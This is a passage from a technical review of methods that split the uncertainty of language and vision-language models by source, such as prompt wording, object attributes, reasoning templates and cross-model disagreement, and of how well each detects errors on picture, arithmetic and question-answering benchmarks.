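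Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is sampling noise, because ten answers per prompt are rather few for this calculation. A model that picks at random under every prompt has a residual uncertainty of 1 bit and no other component. When the residual is estimated from ten answers per prompt, it averages only about 0.92 bits, and most of the difference, about 0.06 bits, is counted in the wording component instead.

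### The calibration test

To find out which component is useful, Yang and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between each component and the error rate on a small development set of images with known answers. They call this a calibration test, and they call a component with a strong positive correlation an "effective calibrator". They then use each measure to detect errors on the whole collection.

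| Measure | InternVL2-4B: correlation with error | InternVL2-4B: AUROC | Llava-1.6-7B: correlation with error | Llava-1.6-7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Attribute component | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Wording component | −0.37 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.36 |
| Residual uncertainty | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Total uncertainty had almost no linear relationship with error and ranked errors only a little better than chance. The attribute component did much better on both measures. It was also better for choosing which answers a system should withhold. For InternVL, the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over all amounts of withholding, was 0.84 with the attribute component and 0.69 with total uncertainty.

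The wording component is also informative, but in the wrong direction. Its AUROC of 0.25 becomes 0.75 if the ranking is reversed, which is nearly as good as the attribute component. Knowing to reverse it requires labelled examples, which is a good argument for the development set. Assuming that varied answers indicate errors would have been harmful here.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the attribute component works because a model can be good with colours and poor with spatial relations, so its answers diverge where its binding is weak. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report accuracy for each attribute, which would test it directly. They also don't explain how they turned an image's error rate into the right-or-wrong label that AUROC requires.

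### Training on the least uncertain answers

Self-training means fine-tuning a model on its own answers, without correct labels. It helps only if most of the chosen answers are right, so Yang and colleagues used it as a second test of each measure. For each one, they fine-tuned the model on its own predictions for the 30 per cent of samples with the lowest uncertainty.

| Measure used for selection | InternVL2-4B: accuracy afterwards | Change | Llava-1.6-7B: accuracy afterwards | Change |
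|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute component | 0.73 | +0.10 | 0.79 | +0.21 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.62 | +0.04 |
| Residual uncertainty | 0.52 | −0.11 | 0.45 | −0.13 |
| Wording component | 0.41 | −0.23 | 0.38 | −0.20 |

Selecting images by the wording component left both models worse than a coin flip. This fits the negative correlation, since the models erred most on images with a low wording component, and fine-tuning on them reinforced the mistakes. InternVL's vision part stayed frozen during training, so the gain from the attribute component came from better use of what the model already extracted from the images.

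Yang and colleagues report only one run per condition, so changes of −0.03 and +0.04 for total uncertainty are hard to tell from zero. They also report no comparison with a random 30 per cent of the samples. The large differences between measures are more convincing, because every selection used the same share of the data. But the test set is the whole collection, which evidently includes the images used for fine-tuning, so the gains may not carry over to new images.

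### How much follows from having two answers

Before self-training, InternVL was right 63 per cent of the time and Llava 58 per cent, on a task where guessing gives 50. These accuracies matter a great deal for the result on total uncertainty. As shown earlier, with two groups of answers, an image's total uncertainty depends only on its error rate and is the same at 30 per cent as at 70. The correlation between total uncertainty and error rate therefore depends only on how the error rates are distributed across images.

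Small shifts in the distribution of error rates can change the correlation greatly. If the error rates are spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent, the correlation is zero. If they are spread between 20 and 70 per cent, it is about 0.6, and between 30 and 80 per cent, about −0.6. The measured correlation of 0.07 is what one would expect if the model's error rates extend about equally far above and below 50 per cent. A model with an error rate below 50 per cent on every image would have shown a strong positive correlation on the same images.

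Total uncertainty does fail to reveal the errors of these two small models from 2024 on this task, but this is because they perform poorly, so we can infer little about stronger models. The result for the attribute component is more interesting because the symmetry of entropy doesn't produce it. If anything, the symmetry should weaken it, since the component can't exceed total uncertainty and so must shrink as the error rate approaches 100 per cent.

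As evidence of confident errors, Yang and colleagues point to a cluster with high error and low total uncertainty in a scatter plot of InternVL's images. This cluster is puzzling because the plot's error axis runs only from about 0.3 to 0.8. With two groups of answers, error rates in this range correspond to a total uncertainty between 0.72 and 1 bit, so no image could have a total uncertainty near zero.

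One possible explanation is that they rescaled the uncertainties before plotting them. That would fit the axis, which runs from 0 to 1 for the total and for each component, but they don't mention any rescaling. In that case, "low" means only "lower than for the other images", and a filter set at half a bit would have stopped every image in the plot. Another possibility is that the groups and the error judgements did not match. For example, GPT-4o was instructed to count a refusal as wrong, although a refusal names neither object.

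If the uncertainties were rescaled, the experiment shows that total uncertainty ranked these images badly, but it doesn't show that the models were confidently wrong about whole images. They could still have been confidently wrong on individual prompts, giving one answer ten times out of ten when the object had one name and the opposite answer when it had another. A user who asks the question once, in one form, would encounter this kind of error.

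### Sample sizes that do not match

A correlation and its p-value together imply a sample size. For InternVL, the implied size is about 100 images for the total, the wording component and the residual, but about 30 for the attribute component. For Llava, it is about 210 for the total, 94 for the wording component, 28 for the attribute component and 1,600 for the residual. The appendix gives the size of the full collection but not of the development set, so it doesn't show how many images each correlation used.

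The appendix also gives different values for two of the InternVL correlations. The correlation for the attribute component is 0.46 instead of 0.57, with a p-value consistent with a sample of about 55 images, and the correlation for the total is 0.17 instead of 0.07. Yang and colleagues also make a smaller error in a caption, where they describe the residual as negatively correlated. The table below it gives a correlation of 0.01 and labels it random, which the AUROC of 0.49 supports.

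These discrepancies cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the main conclusion. A correlation of 0.57 from 30 images has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.77, and one of 0.46 from 55 images has an interval of 0.22 to 0.65, so both are clearly above zero. For the total, a correlation of 0.07 from 100 images has an interval of −0.13 to 0.26, so a weak positive relationship remains possible. The discrepancies do undermine close comparisons between rows, because the components add up to the total only when all of them come from the same images.

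The results are also open to doubt because GPT-4o wrote the prompts, sorted the answers and served as judge, and Yang and colleagues report no human check of its work. If a rephrasing accidentally changed the question, the resulting disagreement would count as wording uncertainty in the model under test.

### Does varying the wording help or hurt?

Other experiments have found that rephrasing helps detect errors, which seems to contradict the negative wording component. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) tested rephrasing on multiple-choice science questions with two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. In most cases, it improved AUROC by 10 to 40 per cent over a simple baseline.

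*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) is a closer comparison because it also uses pictures. Liu, Wang and He showed GPT-4o an image with four descriptions, two true and two false, and asked it for a true one. They used 1,000 images from each of two datasets, VL_Checklist and CREPE. They were concerned that accidental features of a prompt, such as its phrasing, the order of the options or their labels, push the model towards an answer and distort the measured uncertainty. To cancel these biases, they averaged the answer probabilities over ten prompts that differed in one such feature and took the entropy of the average.

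| Prompts used for the entropy | AUROC on VL_Checklist | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, once | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| The same prompt, ten times | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Ten rephrased prompts | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Ten prompts with reordered options | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| Ten prompts with reassigned labels | 0.767 | 0.641 |
| Sum of the last three entropies (30 prompts) | 0.812 | 0.659 |

Repeating the same prompt added little, so the gains come from varying the prompt and not just from asking more often. Resizing, rotating or adding noise to the images helped less. All three together reached 0.770 and 0.629.

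Liu and colleagues used the total entropy after averaging over wordings, whereas the negative correlation is with the wording component alone. The tasks also differ. With two true descriptions out of four, a random choice is right half the time, so only a systematic mistake can push the error rate above one half. Below that rate, more disagreement generally goes with more error. InternVL and Llava had error rates around or above one half on many images, where the relationship can reverse. Neither experiment therefore shows that rephrasing is always useful or always harmful.

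Because each question has two right answers, Liu and colleagues could also separate two kinds of spread:

$$H_{\text{total}} = H_{\text{epistemic}} + P(\text{correct})\,H_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic term treats the two true descriptions as a single outcome and measures the spread between it and the false ones. The aleatoric term measures the spread between the true descriptions. If a model gives the true descriptions 0.4 each and the false ones 0.1 each, the epistemic part is 0.64 nats and the total is 1.19, so nearly half the total comes from a harmless choice between right answers. The split requires knowing which descriptions are true, so it can be used for analysis but not as a filter.

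With this split, epistemic entropy was lower for a single prompt than for the averaged prompts, so a single prompt made the model look more certain than it was. This gap widened as the model's real confidence fell. For GPT-4o on VL_Checklist, the order of the options had the largest effect, with the gap growing by about 0.076 for each 0.1 drop in confidence. The pattern was statistically significant for all twelve combinations of bias and dataset with GPT-4o, but for only eight of twelve with Qwen2-VL, an open model.

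The direction of this effect is unsurprising because part of the pattern follows from the mathematics. The entropy of an averaged distribution can't be lower than the average of the separate entropies, and when the averaged confidence is close to 1, the total entropy is close to zero, which leaves little for a single prompt to understate. The practical consequence is still serious, because a single prompt understates uncertainty most on the questions where the model knows least. The improvement in AUROC is independent evidence that this distortion matters.

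*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses paraphrases differently, taking the share of uncertainty that comes from paraphrasing as a measure of how sensitive a model is to its input. It also objects to entropy in general because sorting answers into separate groups ignores partial similarities between them, so it measures the variance of numerical representations of the answers instead. This objection is fair for long answers but matters little when the only possible answers are two objects on a table.

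### Asking for the opposite

Changing the name or the wording leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that ignores the picture and always gives one answer passes unnoticed. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, address this by also asking questions whose right answer is the opposite. Their score has two parts:

$$U = -\log q_{\text{same}}(\hat y)\;-\;\log q_{\text{opposite}}(y\neq\hat y)$$

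Here $\hat y$ is the model's original answer, $q_{\text{same}}(\hat y)$ is the probability that the model keeps this answer on equivalent questions, and $q_{\text{opposite}}(y\neq\hat y)$ is the probability that it changes the answer on reversed questions.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 95 per cent of the time to both "Is the cat left of the car?" and "Is the cat right of the car?" Its answers to equivalent questions hardly vary, so the first part is 0.05 nats. It changes its answer 5 per cent of the time when the question is reversed, so the second part is 3.0 nats. A model that reads the picture correctly and changes its answer 95 per cent of the time scores 0.05 on both parts.

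Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the score with five vision-language models on two-choice spatial questions, 143 from one dataset and 100 from another. They report a relative improvement of 33.3 per cent in AUROC for vision models. The method can be used without knowing the correct answers, which makes it more practical than checking the model's answers against them. But it detects insensitivity rather than error. A model that consistently swaps left and right would change its answer every time the question is reversed, so it would score as well as a perfect model despite getting every answer wrong.

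### Locating the source in real photographs

In the two-object experiment, the researchers knew where the variation came from because they introduced it. A deployed system receives one photograph and one question, and a doubtful answer could come from a blurred image, a vague question or a mismatch between them. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing uncertainty scores can help identify the cause. It used 600 examples from VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind users, with 150 each for image problems, text problems, mismatches and clean inputs, and applied nine uncertainty methods to four models.

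No method worked in every case. Semantic entropy separated vague questions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.89, depending on the model. For poor images, the range was 0.56 to 0.85. These figures measure how well semantic entropy detects flawed inputs, not wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs for the two-object task.

The benchmark's test of errors bears more directly on confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues took computer-generated scenes, damaged the image or the question, and counted how often a previously right answer became wrong. They then checked whether uncertainty rose more in those cases. Blurring the image made Qwen-VL wrong on 64.7 per cent of questions about objects' attributes, compared with 25.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 12.7 per cent for LLaVA. Yet in all three models, the new errors caused by blur correlated only weakly with the change in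 uncertainty. Blur can evidently change a model's answer without making its answers much more varied.

Wang and colleagues contrast this with typing mistakes, which they say do little damage even though the scores responded to them more strongly. Typing mistakes did little damage to Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini, causing errors on 7.3 per cent of attribute questions. For LLaVA, however, the figure was 22.7 per cent, well above its figure for blur. The weak response to blur is the more reliable finding, and it is worrying for anyone who relies on total uncertainty with ordinary photographs.

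A broader comparison suggests that the AUROC for total uncertainty in the two-object experiment was not unusual. *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, by Shi, Yue and colleagues, tested 13 vision-language models on three sets of questions, slightly blurring the images and paraphrasing the text. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.75. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.69 on InternVL2-8B, a larger relative of the model used in the tabletop task, and it was not clearly better at detecting errors on the newer InternVL3-14B, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69.

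Shi and colleagues also split disagreement into two parts, but by content instead of cause. They separate answers that differ but are compatible from answers that contradict each other. Combining the two parts raised the AUROC for InternVL2-8B by only 0.004 to 0.013 over semantic entropy, whereas the attribute component improved on total uncertainty by about 0.2 in the two-object experiment. However, Yang and colleagues chose a task where they expected an object's name to matter, and used labelled images to check which component tracked error. A general-purpose split has neither advantage, so a gain of 0.2 is probably closer to the best case than to what a developer should expect on an arbitrary task.

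## Experiments on arithmetic word problems

In one word problem, Paige raises 7 goldfish and 12 catfish in a pond, stray cats eat some of them, and 15 are left. She started with 19 fish, so the cats ate 4. If a model answers 3 every time, it is always wrong, but its answers have zero entropy, so the entropy does not reveal the error.

Yang and colleagues used this problem in their second experiment, which applies the split of total uncertainty to arithmetic. A wrong answer here can be any number, rather than only the other object as in the picture task, so entropy no longer has to fall to zero as the error rate approaches 100 per cent.

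### Six stories and six reasoning prompts

The problems came from SVAMP, a benchmark of short school-level word problems. The model was Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each problem into six versions with different names and entities but the same numbers. In one version of the fish problem, Tom raises 7 rabbits and 12 hamsters, and in another, Jake raises 7 turtles and 12 slugs.

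Yang and colleagues then put each version into six chain-of-thought templates, which ask the model to reason step by step before answering. They don't state how many answers they drew for each of the 36 combinations. If they drew ten, as in the picture task, each problem had 360 answers.

As before, we split predictive uncertainty into an entity component for the names in the story, a prompt component for the reasoning template once the story is fixed, and a residual. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of the answers that remain after some are withheld, averaged over all amounts withheld.

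| Measure | Correlation with error | AUROC | Average accuracy of remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Prompt component | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Entity component | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Residual uncertainty | −0.53 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The prompt component detected errors well, but the entity component barely detected them. Total uncertainty had no linear relationship with error, yet its AUROC was slightly better than chance. These results can differ because the correlation was calculated on the small development set and the AUROC on the whole collection. Yang and colleagues also write that fine-tuning on answers with a low prompt component raised accuracy, but they give no figures.

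### Consistent answers that were more often wrong

The residual's correlation is negative and is the strongest in the table. When Gemma received the same prompt repeatedly, it was wrong most often on the problems it answered most consistently. An AUROC of 0.29 means that in 71 per cent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the lower uncertainty.

This is a serious problem for ordinary filters, most of which repeat a single prompt. With only one prompt, total and residual uncertainty are the same quantity. On these problems, most of the answers such a filter withheld would have been correct.

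A negative correlation could arise if the model usually answered 4 on an easier problem, with occasional slips to different numbers, but misread a harder problem the same way each time, for instance by adding all three numbers and answering 34. Misreading is a more likely cause of the repeated error than bad arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the base version of Gemma 2 9B solved 98.5 per cent of simple additions and 99.5 per cent of simple subtractions.

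Yang and colleagues point to many word problems in their scatter plot that have high error and low total uncertainty. The uncertainty axis again runs from 0 to 1 for every measure, so they probably rescaled the values, and the plot can't show how confident the model was in absolute terms.

### How the terms cancel

The total is the sum of the three components, so its correlation with error is a weighted sum of theirs. Writing $\sigma_o$, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_c$ for the standard deviations of the residual, prompt and entity components, and $\sigma_t$ for that of the total, the measured values give

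$$\rho(U_t,E)=\frac{-0.525\,\sigma_o+0.460\,\sigma_q+0.089\,\sigma_c}{\sigma_t}$$

Yang and colleagues don't report the standard deviations. If the three components were independent and had equal standard deviations, the numerator would be 0.024 times that standard deviation, and the total would have a correlation of 0.01. The sum of the prompt and entity components, without the residual, would have a correlation of 0.39. If the residual's standard deviation were instead 13 per cent larger than the other two, the total would have the measured correlation of −0.02.

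A filter based on total uncertainty can rank two cases as equally risky even when their error rates differ widely. Suppose that, in the fish problem, the model answers 4 in 83 per cent of samples under every template and spreads the other 17 per cent evenly over four wrong numbers. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it residual. Now suppose the model always answers 4 under three templates and always answers 3 under the other three. The total is again 1 bit, but all of it belongs to the prompt component, and the error rate is 50 per cent instead of 17. A filter based on the prompt component would correctly rank the second case as riskier, while one based on the residual would rank it as safer.

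The cancellation is easier to trust here than in the picture experiment because the four p-values are all consistent with a single sample size of about 100 problems. At that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.29 to 0.60 for the prompt component and −0.65 to −0.37 for the residual. For the total, it is −0.22 to 0.17, so a weak relationship in either direction remains possible.

### A model that was wrong half the time

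Yang and colleagues don't report Gemma's accuracy, but it can be estimated from the last column of the table. A score that ranks answers at random doesn't change the average accuracy, however many answers the filter withholds. The entity component ranked Gemma's answers almost at random and the average accuracy was 0.54, so Gemma must have been right only about half the time. The same inference works on the picture task, where the residual ranked InternVL's answers almost at random. The average accuracy there was 0.61, close to InternVL's actual accuracy of 0.63.

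An accuracy of one half is surprisingly low for this benchmark. *Think Beyond Size* (2024) reports 93.0 per cent on SVAMP for Gemma 9B using its own prompting method. Ordinary prompts would probably do somewhat worse, but a drop to one half needs another explanation. Yang and colleagues may have chosen hard problems, some of their templates may have worked badly, or GPT-4o may have marked right answers as wrong. The grading instructions they print for arithmetic are identical to those for the picture task, including advice on comparing the sizes of two objects. This may be only a copying error in the appendix, and the instructions do require counts to match exactly.

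Faulty questions could also make a model look confidently wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 300 SVAMP questions and checked by hand those where at least one strong model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to 3 more. About 75 per cent of the models' errors on the original set were on these flawed questions. In one of them, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the model must say how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. A model that answers 14 every time is right, but its answer counts as a confident error.

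A few such questions can strongly affect the correlation. Suppose residual uncertainty and error rate are unrelated across 90 sound questions, and both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding ten questions with an uncertainty of 0 and an error rate of 1 gives a correlation of −0.29, more than half of the measured value. This example probably overstates the effect in a random sample, because most flawed SVAMP questions are badly written rather than mislabelled, and the model's answers to those may vary. But if Yang and colleagues selected problems that Gemma often got wrong, flawed ones would be overrepresented.

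Flawed questions might also contribute to the positive result for the prompt component. If a question has two readings and different templates lead the model to different ones, the prompt component rises, and only one reading matches the answer key. Rerunning the experiment on the cleaned questions would show how much of each correlation remains.

The main finding therefore rests on one small model and one benchmark with known faults. By January 2025, the stronger models that Vendrow and colleagues tested each made between 0 and 13 errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions, too few to support a correlation like this one. Researchers still use the benchmark with small models. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), for example, includes it in a study of Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, but that study calibrates token probabilities rather than splitting uncertainty by source.

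Larger models still made repeated errors. Vendrow and colleagues found that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often added one to the result of a division that was already a whole number, as if it needed rounding up. They don't report how much its answers varied, but a mistake that follows such a regular pattern could well be a confident error.

### Why the reasoning prompt signals error

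The prompt component correlated positively with error on arithmetic, whereas the wording component correlated negatively with error on pictures. Yang and colleagues explain the arithmetic result by arguing that the structure of a reasoning prompt strongly influences accuracy, while the names in the story are surface details. They also cite earlier work in which combining several prompts improved calibration.

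Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that disagreement between templates was correlated with error for this model. They don't report accuracy for each template, which would show whether some templates lead to better reasoning. They also changed several things at once between the two experiments. The picture task varied the wording of the question, the arithmetic task varied the reasoning instructions, and the models and number of possible answers differed.

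The number of possible answers may account for part of the contrast. Suppose each of the six templates leads the model to a different wrong number, which it repeats every time. The error rate is then 100 per cent, the residual is zero, and the prompt component is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If hard problems often behave this way, the residual will fall and the prompt component will rise as the error rate increases, which is the pattern in the results table. The templates can't produce different wrong answers in the task with two objects on a table, because only one wrong answer is possible.

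Sampling noise probably does not explain the positive correlation between the prompt component and errors. The noise shifts part of the residual into the prompt component, and the shift is largest where the residual is large. On these problems, a large residual went with fewer errors, so the noise should have weakened the correlation.

### Multiplication without written reasoning

Earlier language models struggled with the arithmetic itself. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral-7B on multiplication. After seeing two solved examples, the models had to write the product without working through any steps.

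The experiments used Monte Carlo dropout to measure confidence. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different network on each run, so the spread of answers is more like disagreement within an ensemble than the spread of repeated samples from one fixed model.

Both Llama models confidently and correctly predicted that the first digit of 592 × 392 (232,064) is 2, but they produced the final 4 in only about 20 per cent of samples. The last digit should be easier, because it depends only on 2 × 2, while finding the first digit can require the whole multiplication. The table shows the average confidence in the correct digit for ten products of two five-digit numbers.

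| Digit | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Last | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Last, when the prompt supplies all earlier digits correctly | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues think the models found the first digit by rounding, since 600 × 400 also begins with 2, but they did not test this. The improvement in the last row is odd, because the last digit of a product does not depend on the other digits. The researchers suggest that a model's internal state depends on whether the digits so far are right. Length may be a simpler factor. In the example, both Llama models most often ended the number where the sixth digit should have been, so supplying the first five digits may have helped them place the last one.

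In that example, the failure on the last digit was not a confident error, because the answers varied and a filter on their spread could detect that. The averages are less clear, because a confidence of 0.13 in the correct digit could mean that the model scattered its guesses or that it preferred one wrong digit.

Models have improved much since then. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, though frontier models still can't solve five-digit ones this way. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplications. They found that in small Qwen models, wrong digits at the low end of the product mostly had the correct parity, while errors at the high end tended to be off by one because of a faulty carry. A model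 could easily repeat an off-by-one carry from sample to sample. Getting only the parity right leaves more room for variation, since a model that should write 4 could still write 0, 2, 6 or 8.

### Splitting uncertainty on other benchmarks

More recent work has tested similar splits on other questions. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, computed three separate semantic entropies for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. Each holds everything fixed except one source of variation:

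- For the input score, GPT-5-nano wrote five paraphrases of the question, and the model answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next token.
- For the knowledge score, they trained five variants of the model, each with its own small set of added weights, and took one answer from each.
- For the decoding score, they drew five random answers to the original question from the original model.

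The input score resembles a wording component, and the decoding score resembles the residual. But the three scores don't add up to a total, so they can't show the kind of cancellation seen on SVAMP.

The parts of the variance-based split in *Mapping from Meaning* do sum to the total. The paper tested GPT-3.5 on the first 1,000 questions from each of two factual benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With the number of samples per question fixed, spreading them over several paraphrases gave a higher AUROC than drawing them all from one wording. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.835 with twelve samples of one wording to 0.874 with twelve samples spread over four paraphrases. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.692 to 0.720 with six paraphrases.

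The table compares these results with results on SVAMP. The GSM8K rows and the first two TriviaQA rows come from Taparia and colleagues. GSM8K contains harder school problems that take several steps. The GPT-3.5 row uses four paraphrases with three samples each.

| Questions and model | What varied | AUROC of that variation | AUROC of repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, Gemma-2-9B-it | Reasoning prompt | 0.82 | 0.29 |
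| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | Paraphrase | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | Paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | Paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | Paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | Paraphrase | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On trivia, both kinds of variation indicate error, so they do not cancel out when combined. For GPT-3.5, the combined score was as good as either part, as expected if most trivia errors occur when the model's answers vary. Confident errors still occurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film instead of *The Kentuckian*. Among TriviaQA questions in the lowest band on both the input and decoding scores, 17 per cent of answers were wrong.

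The type of training may matter too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, spreading twelve samples over six paraphrases raised the TriviaQA AUROC of the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 0.792 to 0.836, while the base version's rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. The paper argues that chat training makes a model depend more on exact wording. If so, varying the prompt should help most with chat models such as Gemma-2-9B-it, which are the kind people use.

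On GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B's more consistent answers to repeated sampling of one prompt were more often wrong, as on SVAMP. Answers that agreed across paraphrases of a question were also more often wrong, which differs from the SVAMP result for varied prompts. The two benchmarks may not conflict, because a paraphrase changes the question but not the reasoning instructions. In that respect it is closer to the rewording in the picture task, which also had an AUROC well below 0.5.

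Taparia and colleagues attribute the weak GSM8K results to confident but incorrect reasoning, but their calibration figures make that hard to accept. They rescaled each uncertainty score to a 0–1 range and compared it with the failure rate. For Gemma's input score, the average gap was 0.92. A gap that large means either nearly all answers were marked wrong while uncertainty was close to 0, or nearly all were marked right while uncertainty was close to 1. The first case would fit their explanation if the grading were sound. The second would contradict it, and could happen if the grouping step put five differently worded solutions with the same final number into five separate groups.

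The grading rule is also unclear. In the main text, an answer counts as correct if its word sequence overlaps enough with the reference, so a worked solution with a wrong final number could pass. In the appendix, the answer and the reference must imply each other. Until someone regrades the answers by their final numbers, the GSM8K rows are weak evidence for or against the SVAMP result. A better test would vary both the paraphrase and the reasoning prompt on the same cleaned problems with the same model. This would show whether the pattern is specific to reasoning prompts or results from Gemma's high error rate.

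## Comparisons between independently trained models

If a model answers 3 to the goldfish problem every time, sampling more answers from it will not reveal the mistake. A second model, trained by another company on a different mix of text, may well answer 4, and the disagreement would indicate a possible mistake. The comparison works only when the second model doesn't make the same mistake, and recent measurements show that language models share mistakes more often than chance would predict.

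### Two similarities and the gap between them

Hamidieh and colleagues turn the idea into a score that needs only the text of the answers. They sample several answers from the model under test and several from each of a few comparison models. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it possible to calculate how similar any two answers are, up to a maximum of 1. The average similarity between pairs of answers from the tested model is its self-similarity, $S_{\text{own}}$. The average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models is the cross-model similarity, $S_{\text{cross}}$. The score has two parts:

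$$\underbrace{1-S_{\text{own}}}_{\text{own spread}}\;+\;\underbrace{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{disagreement}}\;=\;1-S_{\text{cross}}$$

Hamidieh and colleagues call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, the second epistemic uncertainty, and their sum total uncertainty. Yang and colleagues use "total uncertainty" for something close to the first part alone, which is one model's own spread. This is why one paper can recommend "total uncertainty" while the other finds it nearly useless.

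A model that gives the same answer every time has a self-similarity of 1.0. If its similarity to the other models is 0.2, its own spread is 0, the disagreement is 0.8, and the sum is 0.8. A model that splits its samples evenly between two unrelated answers has a self-similarity of 0.5. If its cross-model similarity is also 0.2, its own spread is 0.5, the disagreement is 0.3, and the sum is again 0.8. A filter on own spread would stop only the second model, while a filter on the sum would treat both alike.

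The disagreement term approximates the distance between the tested model and an ideal one, using the average of the comparison models because no ideal model is available. As a result, a model that is right when all the others are wrong also gets a high score. The term can miss differences between models too. If the tested model splits evenly between two answers and the others always give the first, both similarities are 0.5 and the disagreement is zero.

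### Results on ten tasks

The main experiment used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. Both scores used ten answers per question. Own spread took all ten from the tested model, and the sum took two from each of the five models. Llama-3-70B judged whether the tested model's first answer was correct by comparing it with reference answers. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in 98 of 100 cases, and a manual check of another 100 answers disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6 per cent.

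The table shows averages over the five models. The last two columns give the accuracy of the 80 per cent of answers with the lowest uncertainty by each score.

| Task | AUROC, own spread | AUROC, disagreement alone | AUROC, sum | Accuracy at 80% coverage, own spread | Accuracy at 80% coverage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 66.2% | 69.2% |
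| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| WMT16 (German–English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 57.2% | 57.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 59.5% | 60.2% |
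| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 39.5% | 40.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The translation AUROCs are averages of the five per-model results. Another table in the paper gives 0.32 for own spread and 0.38 for the sum, but the per-model results contradict these values.

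The sum had a higher AUROC than own spread on all ten tasks, but the evidence is much stronger for some tasks than for others. On CoQA and WMT16, each model got only 3 to 9 of the 100 prompts wrong, so the large gains there depend on how the scores ranked a few errors. The HotpotQA result is more convincing because each model made 29 to 42 errors. Average accuracy on HotpotQA was about 63 per cent. Withholding the most uncertain fifth of answers raised it to 66 per cent with own spread and 69 per cent with the sum. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 79 per cent.

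Disagreement alone ranked errors barely better than chance on six of the ten tasks. This is because the disagreement term is the sum minus the model's own spread, so where that spread is itself a sign of error, subtracting it removes useful information. The sum is more useful in practice. It measures how little a model's answers resemble those of other models, and developers can calculate it without calculating the two parts separately.

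The spread of a model's own answers was also a poor guide to its errors for larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding disagreement between models to this measure raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

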